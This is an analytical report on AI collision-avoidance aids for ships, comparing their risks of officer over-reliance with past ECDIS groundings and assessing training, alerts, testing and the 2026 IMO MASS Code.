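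To recommend a manoeuvre, the software has to compare possible ones. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, use a planner that tries a range of changes to the ship's course and speed and predicts the result of each. It adds up a cost for each option:

total cost = collision risk + breaches of the rules + departure from the planned course and speed + change from the previous course and speed

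The planner picks the option with the lowest total and repeats the calculation every five seconds. That total does not include depth, and the researchers left grounding hazards out of their test scenarios to keep the scenarios simple. They also assumed that the system had the other vessels' exact positions. These simplifications are reasonable for a study of how to explain a manoeuvre, but they remove two of the main ways the advice could be wrong.

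### Setting the warning time

The limit in the fifth step plays much the same part as the safety contour and guard zone on an ECDIS. Two ships meeting head-on at 12 knots each close at 24 knots, so a TCPA limit of 6 minutes gives an alert when they are 2.4 nautical miles apart. A 12-minute limit gives it at 4.8 miles. The same limits have very different effects in other encounters:

| Encounter | Closing speed | Distance at 6 minutes | Distance at 12 minutes |
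|---|---|---|---|
| Two ships head-on at 12 knots each | 24 knots | 2.4 miles | 4.8 miles |
| Ship at 12 knots meeting a ferry at 30 knots | 42 knots | 4.2 miles | 8.4 miles |
| Ship at 12 knots overtaking another at 10 knots | 2 knots | 0.2 miles | 0.4 miles |

A 6-minute alert gives ample warning in a head-on meeting but uncomfortably little in overtaking, when the ships would be only about 370 m apart. An aid could avoid this by using a separate distance limit or by varying the limits with the type of encounter. However, the officer would then have more settings to understand, and two settings interacted badly on the Maris 900.

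A longer time limit also produces more needless alerts, though for a less obvious reason than on an ECDIS. If every ship held its course and speed, a 12-minute limit would give the same alerts as a 6-minute limit, only six minutes earlier. In practice, many ships turn during those six minutes, to give way or to follow their own routes, which makes the early alert unnecessary. Raising the CPA limit adds alerts more directly, and in evenly spread traffic, doubling it roughly doubles the number of ships that set off an alert.

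Officers already silence traffic alarms, as the LT Cortesia's crew did with the radar buzzer. As with the contour alarm, most alerts from AI collision-avoidance aids will be false, because most encounters end safely.

An AI aid could reduce the number of alerts by predicting which ships will give way and suppressing the alerts for them. This is an advantage over a fixed limit. But the most important alert is then the one for a ship that should give way and doesn't, and the software would have to detect that failure while there was still time to act.

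### Do people notice wrong advice?

Hardly any research from 2025 or 2026 tests what ships' officers do when collision advice is wrong. The most similar experiment had psychology students as participants, and the most similar one with seafarers used a faulty compass instead of wrong collision advice.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) ran two online experiments in which students chose manoeuvres for a simplified ship on a screen. In each of 40 scenarios, an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to choose. The researchers told the students that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

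| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 56 |
| Turn recommendations that were correct | 28 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Students followed correct turn advice | 72% of the time | 75% of the time |
| Students followed wrong turn advice | 68% of the time | 57% of the time |

In the first experiment, the students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. They did better in the second, when the aid made twice as many mistakes. The extra mistakes may have given the students more practice at noticing them, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The 57% figure is approximate because the paper's separate figures for left and right turns, 46% and 54%, can't average to 57%.

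Half the students in the second experiment also saw a confidence figure for each of the aid's recommendations. They followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so the display may not have made things worse, but it showed no sign of helping. The figures ranged only from 65% to 80%, which may have been too narrow to be useful.

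"Wrong" advice in these experiments meant the opposite of the turn that scored best on a combination of safety, efficiency and the collision regulations, so it was not necessarily dangerous. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed much further from the other ship than those who rejected it. The results therefore show that people often fail to tell a worse recommendation from a better one, but not that they would follow advice into an obvious collision. Trained officers would presumably do better, though they might also trust an approved system more than students trust an online exercise.

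*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) tested 60 seafarers for 30 minutes each in a bridge simulator. Half were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least a year at sea. While they kept watch and did paperwork, the compass that guided the autopilot began to drift by one degree a minute. The ship slowly left its course, but the faulty compass still showed the right heading. A cross-track alarm sounded twelve and a half minutes later.

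Only 18 of the 60 participants noticed the fault, nine before the alarm and nine after it, and only three diagnosed it fully. The alarm alerted nine of the 51 people who had not already noticed, or 18%, in the five minutes that remained. Other alarms had been sounding every five minutes for realism, which may be why so many disregarded this one.

Each participant watched a five-minute video before the exercise. Half of those whose video covered complacency and awareness noticed the fault, compared with 10% of those whose video covered the equipment. The difference is large, but the complacency video had practically described what to look for, and participants took the test immediately afterwards. No group went without a video, so the experiment can't show how untrained officers would have done.

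The compass drift resembles a missing collision warning because the display looked normal while the danger grew. But only one other vessel was nearby. Officers in heavier traffic would probably look out of the window more and might notice sooner that something was wrong.

### Trust and explanations

Other recent studies measure seafarers' opinions of such aids more than their ability to catch the aids' mistakes. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed 66 maritime professionals and students two traffic situations, first without and then with an assistant's recommendation, which was always right. Respondents mostly said the recommendations had not changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising because their own decisions were generally right too.

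Their worries about faulty sensor data and loss of skill were close to the complaints about ECDIS, and one wrote that the officer "would stop thinking by himself". Others thought the assistant would give young officers confidence, though the same officer could gain confidence and lose skill.

In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) had 26 people watch an autonomous ship avoid a vessel approaching from starboard. Their trust rose during routine navigation, fell sharply when the system chose and carried out a manoeuvre, and then partly recovered. Turning very early or very late reduced trust. The participants could not take control, so the study doesn't show when they would have intervened. Trust ratings also predict behaviour poorly. In the first of the student experiments, differences in trust accounted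 for only about a fifth of the variation in how often people followed the aid.

Explanations might help an officer judge a recommendation, but the evidence is limited. Jose and colleagues' system explains a manoeuvre by comparing it with an alternative, for example by showing that the alternative would bring the ships closer together. Four experienced mariners who tried it generally liked it, but were less sure that it gave them enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. They could also pause and rewind the video, which an officer cannot do at sea. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that showing more of a system's reasoning did not improve every aspect of people's awareness, and noticed a tendency towards passive decisions.

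### When silence means nothing

The CSL Thames's third officer knew that the guard zone was supposed to warn him of danger. According to MAIB, this was partly why he felt no need to check the ship's position for 15 minutes. However, the alarm could not make a sound. This lesson applies directly to collision-avoidance aids, and may be more serious for them because silence has more possible meanings. It may mean that no ship is on a collision course, that one is but has not yet reached the alert limit, or that the sensors have missed one.

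Combining sensors reduces the risk of missing a small boat, but by less than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates. If radar and cameras each missed a hypothetical 10% of small boats, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. But heavy rain can hide a small boat from both at once, and the boat may have no AIS. The combined system is therefore weakest in the conditions that also limit the officer's view most.

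An officer using a collision-avoidance aid has one advantage over the Ovit's chief officer, who could not see the bank beneath the water. In clear weather, the officer can compare the aid's display with the ships outside, so every encounter gives some evidence of how well the aid works. Officers might therefore become better at judging when to trust a collision aid than they were with contour alarms. They would learn least about how the aid performs in fog and about the rare vessels it misses.

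### Safe from the ship, aground on the shoal

Aids that ignore depth could easily repeat the CSL Thames's mistake, because the standard response to a head-on meeting is a turn to starboard, whatever lies on that side. The MAIB thought such a turn might have been appropriate in the open sea but not in a narrow channel. The LT Cortesia grounded after a similar turn.

Officers may be especially likely to accept this kind of bad advice because it looks like good seamanship. In the first student experiment, participants followed correct advice to turn right 82% of the time, but correct advice to turn left only 61%. Turning right agreed with the rules they had just learned. Qualified officers know those rules far better, so their preference for turning right may be even stronger, though nobody measured this.

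Some systems do check depth. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of one designed to avoid both collisions and groundings. Like a route planner, such a system can check depth reliably only if its depth limit is right. If it had copied the 10 m contour from the CSL Thames's ECDIS, it would have treated water charted at 10.1 m as safe, and the ship would have touched bottom there. The limit would have been 13 cm too shallow, or about 1.5 m too shallow at a tide height of zero.

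Accounting for depth can also leave the software without a good option. In a narrow channel, the turn that the rules favour may lead onto a shoal, while a turn to port may confuse the other ship. Slowing down is sometimes the answer, but one of Jose and colleagues' mariners said officers rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Officers may resist a sound but unfamiliar recommendation more than a familiar turn that leads into shallow water.

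### Where the comparison fails

Other ships react, so a recommendation can be right when the aid makes it and wrong a minute later. In the earlier example, two ships were due to pass half a mile apart, each with the other to starboard. If the other ship turns 10° to starboard with 10 minutes left, the CPA falls to about 0.15 miles (280 m). The other ship's officer might naturally make that turn if the ships seemed to be meeting head-on. Own ship could turn 10° to port to widen the gap, but if both ships turned at the same moment, the turns would cancel out and the gap would stay at half a mile. A larger turn by the other ship would narrow the gap.

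Hansen (2024) points out that uncertainty about the angle of an encounter and the closest point of approach (CPA) can easily lead to different assessments of the same situation on two approaching ships. Better software on one ship does not remove this problem, because the other ship has its own sensors and officer. Two AI aids could disagree in the same way. The ECDIS groundings offer no guidance on this problem, because a grounding on a charted shoal involves only one ship's assessment of the situation.

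Three of the four mariners in Jose and colleagues' study rejected the collision-avoidance system's proposal in a scenario with two ships approaching head-on, because they wanted to talk to the other vessels and agree on a different manoeuvre. The simulated ships held their course regardless, so the study couldn't show whether talking would have worked.

Detection errors also differ from settings errors. On the Ovit, investigators could find the wrong contour setting and say what it should have been. If image-recognition software mistakes a small boat for a wave, there may be no wrong setting to find, and nothing the officer could have entered to prevent it. A better question is how many such errors a system can tolerate. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) run collision avoidance in a traffic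 simulator to establish how good the system's picture of its surroundings needs to be. This could give manufacturers a standard to meet, but it wouldn't help an officer on watch know which boat the system had missed.

Officers also often have less time to act when avoiding a collision, mainly because nobody can check an encounter in advance. A shoal is on the chart before the voyage starts, and several people can check the route in port. In an encounter, the officer may have to judge the traffic, the advice and the depth of water within a few minutes. Late detection leaves even less time. At a closing speed of 24 knots, a vessel first detected a mile away is two and a half minutes from collision. The difference is smaller if one counts only the time after an alarm. The guard zone was set to 2 minutes on the BBC Marmara, 10 on the CSL Thames and 15 on the Ovit, so a TCPA limit of 6 or 12 minutes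 falls within the same range.

Officers have less time to check a collision-avoidance recommendation than a planned route, so it is less realistic to rely on them as a check on the software. The Ovit's master had days when he could have checked the route. An officer who receives a recommended turn with six minutes left can reject it if it is obviously wrong, but probably doesn't have time to work out whether a plausible turn is the best one.

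### The tired officer on watch alone

The best argument for these aids is that they keep scanning when the officer is inattentive or asleep. Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026) makes this case for electronic lookouts on long, quiet watches, when fatigue and boredom lead to oversights. The accident record supports it, since the Emma Janneke's master and the Danio's chief officer both fell asleep on watch. An aid that detected an approaching ship and woke the officer would be valuable even if it gave several false alerts a night.

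Companies that sell such aids cite figures in their favor, but these are claims and do not measure the aids' benefit. Orca AI cites a classification society's analysis in which human failures on board directly caused 46% of collisions involving container ships, mainly through poor lookout or wrong decisions. Even if the figure is correct, an aid that prevented half of those collisions would reduce the total by 23%, before counting any that it helped to cause. The figure also leaves out the collisions that officers prevented.

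Maritime Professional's *Tech Talk* reports a company's statement that its system performed "excellently" in more than 250 collision scenarios in busy, narrow waters. The statement gives no error rate. Even if the system had no failures in a random sample of 250 real encounters, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one encounter in 83 (3 ÷ 250, by the rule of three at 95% confidence). Scenarios a company chooses for itself are unlikely to be a random sample.

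Over-reliance on an aid would not necessarily cancel its benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tired officer working alone misses 20% of dangerous approaches, an aid misses 5%, and their misses are unrelated. The table shows the share of dangerous approaches that both would miss.

| Officer's own lookout | Officer acts on every alert | Officer acts on half the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, as before | 1% | 10.5% |
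| Misses 60%, because of relying on the aid | 3% | 31.5% |
| Misses everything | 5% | 52.5% |

An officer who stops looking but acts on every alert misses 5% of dangers, compared with 20% without the aid. An officer who keeps looking but ignores half the alerts also misses fewer dangers than without the aid. The aid makes things worse only when the officer both looks less and ignores alerts, as officers on several of the grounded ships did with ECDIS.

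## Which remedies worked for ECDIS, and do AI aids have them?

There is no good evidence that any single remedy for ECDIS misuse has reduced groundings. Officers score higher when they repeat a test, and port inspectors have detained ships whose officers were unfamiliar with the system, but neither shows that accidents became rarer. AI navigation aids have only some of the equivalent safeguards. In 2026 IMO included versions of most of these safeguards in a voluntary code for autonomous ships, but the code probably does not cover most aids that only advise an officer.

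| Remedy | Best evidence of an effect on ECDIS use | What IMO's code for autonomous ships asks for |
|---|---|---|
| General and model-specific training | Higher scores on a repeated test | Extra training on the ship's systems, with no syllabus |
| Common interface rules | Seafarers' opinions | Design suited to the users, but no common layout |
| Ranking and reducing alerts | Little, and alarm counts on some new ships are still high | One alert per situation where practicable |
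| S-100 charts | None yet | Access to all the chart data a voyage plan needs |
| Functional tests | None | Full tests at first, then yearly tests as appropriate |
| Inspections that test use | Detentions of ships with unfamiliar officers | Yearly surveys that include operating records |

The most encouraging accident figure is an insurer's count of total losses from grounding, which fell from 29 in 2012 to one in 2021. Cunningham and Smith (2023) cite it in *ECDIS*, a paper for a British association of master mariners, and suggest that ECDIS may have contributed to the fall. The dates roughly match its introduction. But total losses are only the worst groundings, so the count would exclude the Ovit and the Commodore Clipper. Better salvage could also reduce the number. Mandatory ECDIS, wider training and new display rules all arrived in the same decade, so the trend can't show which of them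 helped.

### Does the code cover an aid that only advises?

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to individual functions, even on a ship with a crew, so a crewed ship that steered itself around traffic could come under it. A ship has to meet these conditions:

- It is a cargo ship within the main SOLAS safety rules, which the US Coast Guard summarises as 500 gross tonnage or more.
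- It has systems that enable autonomous or remote operation.
- Its flag state considers the other rules impracticable or insufficient.

The Code therefore leaves out passenger ships such as the Commodore Clipper. Whether it covers advisory aids is less clear. It defines a system as autonomous if it can determine "control actions" without human intervention, and its definition of control actions includes acquiring and analysing information. On a literal reading, software that finds and tracks other ships by itself would qualify. But the preamble states that "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS", and the navigation chapter deals with systems that can navigate the ship themselves or let someone ashore do so. A flag state would probably treat an ordinary ship with an advisory aid as outside the Code, but it could decide otherwise.

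The Code will remain voluntary for years. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group kept the 2030 target but accepted that it might have to change.

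### Training

Officers on ships that navigate mainly by ECDIS need a general course and training on the ship's own model. The general course lasts about five days, which some researchers consider too short. The model-specific training can come from the manufacturer, a training centre or another officer on board. Cunningham and Smith call the last option "trickle-down" training and attribute it to the cost of courses and the time they take. An officer who learns this way may also pick up a colleague's misunderstandings.

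Officers on several of the grounded ships had both kinds of training, but nobody knows how many groundings training has prevented.

The largest set of results comes from the marine insurer NorthStandard, whose *ETA ‘Learning from the Data’ report offers first ever industry benchmark* (2026) summarises more than 5,000 assessments by bridge crews from almost 120 of its member companies. The UK Hydrographic Office helped develop the assessment. The table adds figures from Infomarine's *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed*, a reprinted summary of the same results.

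| Topic | Result |
|---|---|
| Updates to the ENC | Two-thirds could not identify them |
| Alarms, alerts and highlights | Half struggled to tell them apart |
| Chart scale when planning | Nearly half did not give priority to the right scale |
| Differences between position datums | About a third lacked understanding |

Infomarine elsewhere says about a third had trouble with updates, but NorthStandard's own figure is two-thirds. Many crews also had trouble with safety contours, chart symbols and checking the ship's position. Some respondents reportedly believed GPS was 100% accurate.

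Poor scores on a topic do not necessarily mean that mistakes in it cause many groundings. The wrong chart scale contributed to the groundings of both the Ovit and the Muros, but misreading chart updates played no reported part in either.

The way crews took the assessment also limits what it can show. NorthStandard's *FAQs ETA* explains that each person answers 48 multiple-choice questions online, on board or at home, within four hours and with breaks allowed. The company sees only fleet-wide results, which gives officers less reason to cheat. But they have time to look up answers, and multiple-choice questions cannot show whether an officer would notice a silent alarm on a night watch. Companies can repeat the assessment as often as they like, so 5,000 assessments may represent far fewer than 5,000 people. The companies also chose to take part, so their crews may be better or worse than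 average.

Scores improved on the second attempt, but it is unclear by how much. NorthStandard puts the gain at "up to 10%", while Ship Management International's *Evidence supports safety impact of NorthStandard ECDIS Training Assessment tool* gives 10% as the average. It is also unclear whether this means 10% of the first score or 10 percentage points. Someone who initially got 29 of the 48 questions right would get about three more right if it means 10% of the score, or about five more if it means percentage points.

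This evidence does not establish the "safety impact" claimed in the headline. People often do better on a second attempt because they remember the questions, and the assessment gives instant feedback. The insurer could test the claim by comparing groundings before and after the assessment's launch at companies that used it and similar companies that did not. This would require many ship-years of data.

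One shipping group, Angelicoussis, gives its officers the assessment before and after a general ECDIS course, which could show what they learn from it. A third attempt six months later would show how much they remembered. NorthStandard's loss prevention director told the UK Hydrographic Office (2026) that knowledge of rarely used features can fade. AMSA advises companies to familiarise officers with the ECDIS each time they join a ship, even one they have served on before.

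Officers may not notice the gaps in their own knowledge. Between December 2021 and December 2022, Hasanspahić and colleagues asked 154 active seafarers whether they knew enough to use ECDIS "proficiently and flawlessly". At least half gave the highest of five ratings, and at least half also gave the highest rating when asked whether they could benefit from more training. These were not the people who took NorthStandard's assessment, and the questionnaire spread by word of mouth, agencies and LinkedIn, so comparing their ratings with the assessment results is only suggestive.

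The questionnaire is also weaker evidence of over-reliance than the researchers imply. They write that most respondents thought modern navigation systems reduced awareness and encouraged over-reliance, but in their results 38% agreed, 31% were neutral and 31% disagreed.

AI aids have no comparable training system. The MASS Code calls for "relevant additional training" on the ship's autonomous systems and evidence that the crew can operate them, but specifies no course. IMO plans to write guidance while ships gain experience with the Code, and to set mandatory training standards later. It also postponed a proposal from Saudi Arabia for the Code to cover human-automation interaction, the topic most relevant to over-reliance. On an ordinary ship with an advisory aid, training probably depends on the owner and the manufacturer.

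The simulator experiment in which a compass slowly drifted would be a better model for that training than a multiple-choice test. It came closer to measuring safety because it tested how many seafarers noticed the fault. Trainers could do the same with an AI aid by occasionally making it suggest a bad route or leave out a vessel.

### A common interface

Names for the XTD and the guard zone vary between manufacturers. Cunningham and Smith's list includes "safety corridor", "cross track limit" and "deviation corridor". In 2019 IMO issued guidelines that standardise some terms, icons, default settings and access to essential functions on ECDIS, radar and integrated navigation systems.

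Respondents to Hasanspahić and colleagues' survey generally agreed that more standardisation would improve safety and usability, with a median rating of four out of five. That rating reflects opinion about a proposed improvement and doesn't measure what the guidelines achieved. A simulator study could time officers as they find and correct a bad safety contour on old and new interfaces. Even if the new interfaces performed better, officers would still have to work out what value to enter.

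In the questionnaire, 70% of seafarers thought that only certain members of the bridge team should be able to change the safety contour, for example with a password. This would stop a junior officer from entering a dangerous value by mistake, but it could keep officers from correcting a bad value, as on the Muros. A log of changes would deter careless ones without preventing corrections.

Under the IMO code, designs should account for users' competence, tasks and working environment, but the code does not prescribe common terms or a common screen for AI systems. Each manufacturer could therefore choose its own name for a warning limit, as happened in the early years of ECDIS. Common terms would be easier to agree on now, before more officers learn the different versions.

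### Fewer and better alerts

IMO's 2010 standard for bridge alert management ranks alerts by urgency as emergency alarms, alarms, warnings or cautions, and lets officers handle alerts from different equipment consistently. The IHO also revised its rules for displaying charts, partly to reduce needless ECDIS alarms. Ships had to have the new edition by the end of August 2017.

The new rules had no obvious large effect on the number of alarms. When the British and Danish investigators sailed with crews in 2018, after that deadline, fewer alarms were still among the changes officers wanted most. Lloyd's Register later counted alarms on two nearly new passenger ships, and the number was still high on one of them. The rules may have prevented some alarms, but nobody seems to have published counts from the same ships before and after the change.

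A new bridge can need more people because of its alarms. Cunningham and Smith describe the maiden voyage of a ship with an integrated bridge, on which the crew had to double the watches to manage the alarms.

For autonomous ships, the MASS Code adopts the principles of bridge alert management. Under the code, each situation should raise no more than one alert where practicable, and the sound should lead the operator to the display with the explanation. This would have helped on the cruise ship where each ECDIS alarm sounded on 12 displays.

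An advisory aid outside the Code could easily make matters worse. Radar already warns of ships that will pass too close, so an officer who adds an AI aid may hear two alerts for the same ship. If the systems use different CPA limits, the alerts may also come minutes apart and seem to concern different ships. Connecting the aid to the existing alert system could prevent this, but most alerts would still be false.

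### S-100 charts

S-100 is the IHO's framework for the next generation of charts and other marine data. IMO has allowed ECDIS built to it since 1 January 2026, and according to NorthStandard, all ECDIS installed from 1 January 2029 must be compatible with it. The rule applies only to new installations, so many ships will probably keep older systems well into the 2030s.

S-100 is the only remedy on the list that addresses the missing contour directly. It can supply denser depth data, water levels and under-keel clearance. With good data, an ECDIS on the Commodore Clipper could have drawn the contour at 6.3 m instead of 10 m and moved it as the tide rose. The officers would then have had less reason to ignore it.

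The benefit depends on the quality of the surveys. A finer contour drawn from old soundings, like those of the Little Russel, would look more precise without being more accurate. Cunningham and Smith also worry that extra layers will complicate an already complex system. So far there have been sea trials, but no results on accidents.

AI route planners should also benefit from the same data, but they need the finer contours less because they can compare each charted depth with a calculated limit. Under the IMO code, an autonomous system that plans voyages should have access to all the chart data it needs. Such a requirement would have been useful for the Meshka, which sailed without detailed charts of the strait where it grounded.

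### Standards and functional tests

A functional test would have been the most direct remedy for the Ovit's silent alarm. MAIB asked the UK agency to propose a yearly test to IMO, but the agency refused, so there are no results to judge such a scheme by. Seven of the nine groundings involved a silent alarm, so an inspector who only checked whether the alarm sounded would probably have found a problem on most of those ships, provided the alarm was already silent when the inspection took place.

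Checking that the alarm made a sound would not have been enough on the Muros, because the guard zone and depth settings also stopped the contour alarm. A better test would simulate an approach to a shoal with the ship's usual settings. It would still be less reliable at finding bad habits than at finding faults, because a crew could switch the alarm off again as soon as the inspector left.

Tests could also address system crashes, which training can't. Crashes were the most frequent ECDIS problem in Hasanspahić and colleagues' questionnaire. In May 2026 IMO approved guidelines for maintaining the software of navigation and communication equipment.

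The MASS Code comes close to the scheme MAIB wanted. It calls for complete testing of a ship's autonomous functions at the first survey, yearly surveys with tests "as appropriate", and another survey after major modifications. Its examples of major modifications include software updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability, but not updates that make the advice worse. An AI aid could pass all its tests in January and miss more small boats after an update in March, even if the software never crashed. A flag state could treat such an update as a major modification, but only if it knew about the update.

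A yearly test also needs a pass mark. ECDIS manufacturers have to meet IMO's performance standard, while the Code mostly sets goals. For example, it says that action to avoid a collision should be timely and should not create another intolerable risk. This is the right goal for a case like the CSL Thames, but the navigation chapter does not specify how early a warning must come or how many vessels a system may miss.

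IMO does not appear to have a separate performance standard for AI aids that only advise, although a flag state or classification society could set its own tests. These could start with known accidents, for example by asking a route planner whether the Commodore Clipper could cross the 5.2 m shoal at low water. A manufacturer could tune its software to pass a fixed set of cases, so the tests would also need cases the manufacturer had not seen.

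A standard would not be sufficient either, since the contour alarm failed on the Ovit's certified ECDIS.

### Inspections that test use

Inspectors can detect when officers do not understand their ECDIS, although inspectors missed the problem on the Ovit and the Commodore Clipper. Of AMSA's 502 detentions from 2018 to 2020, 23 were related to ECDIS, and AMSA connects these to failures in companies' safety management. Over the same period, 13% of the deficiencies it recorded (746 of 5,663) concerned navigation in general.

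This is evidence that the rules were enforced, but it doesn't show that accidents fell. A detention gives an owner a strong reason to train the officers on the detained ship, and perhaps on the rest of the fleet. But AMSA gives a single total for three years, which can't show whether officers improved over that period. Yearly rates per inspection would be more useful, if inspectors tested the same things each year.

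Inspectors also need to know ECDIS. Hasanspahić and colleagues repeat a recommendation that port inspectors be trained in ECDIS, including the problems seafarers have with it. The auditor of the Kaami had no such training.

Inspecting how officers use an AI aid would be harder, because they should sometimes reject its advice. An officer who can find every menu may still accept a bad route. An inspector could show the officer two recommendations, one of them unsafe, and ask which to follow and why. The Code's yearly surveys include the operating records of autonomous systems, but the Code does not require surveyors to test officers this way.

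The Code does give the master a check of this kind on each voyage. The master should verify and approve a voyage plan that an autonomous system has received before the system uses it. This is sensible, but a master can approve a plan without finding its errors, as happened on the Meshka.

### Records of settings and advice

Gaps in the record hampered MAIB's investigations of the Ovit, Muros and Kaami groundings.

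Records under the MASS Code should be fuller. Systems should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operations, including any automated decisions. Owners should give investigators the data on request. The Code does not specifically mention warning limits, software versions or advice that an officer rejected, all of which investigators would need to tell whether the officer had relied on the aid too much or too little.

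Whether an advisory aid outside the Code keeps a good log depends on the manufacturer. If the aid runs on a separate tablet, the ship's voyage data recorder might not record its recommendations. After a grounding, investigators might know that the ship turned to starboard at 0410 but not whether the aid had recommended the turn.

Logs from safe voyages, which investigators almost never see, would be at least as valuable. If owners shared the logs from their AI aids, researchers could count how often officers accepted bad advice without an accident and check whether training or a new alert design changed the rate. IMO intends to collect data on how the Code works before making it mandatory, and in May it invited proposals to its December 2026 session on how to collect that data. Data from ships with purely advisory aids will probably not be included unless their owners volunteer it.
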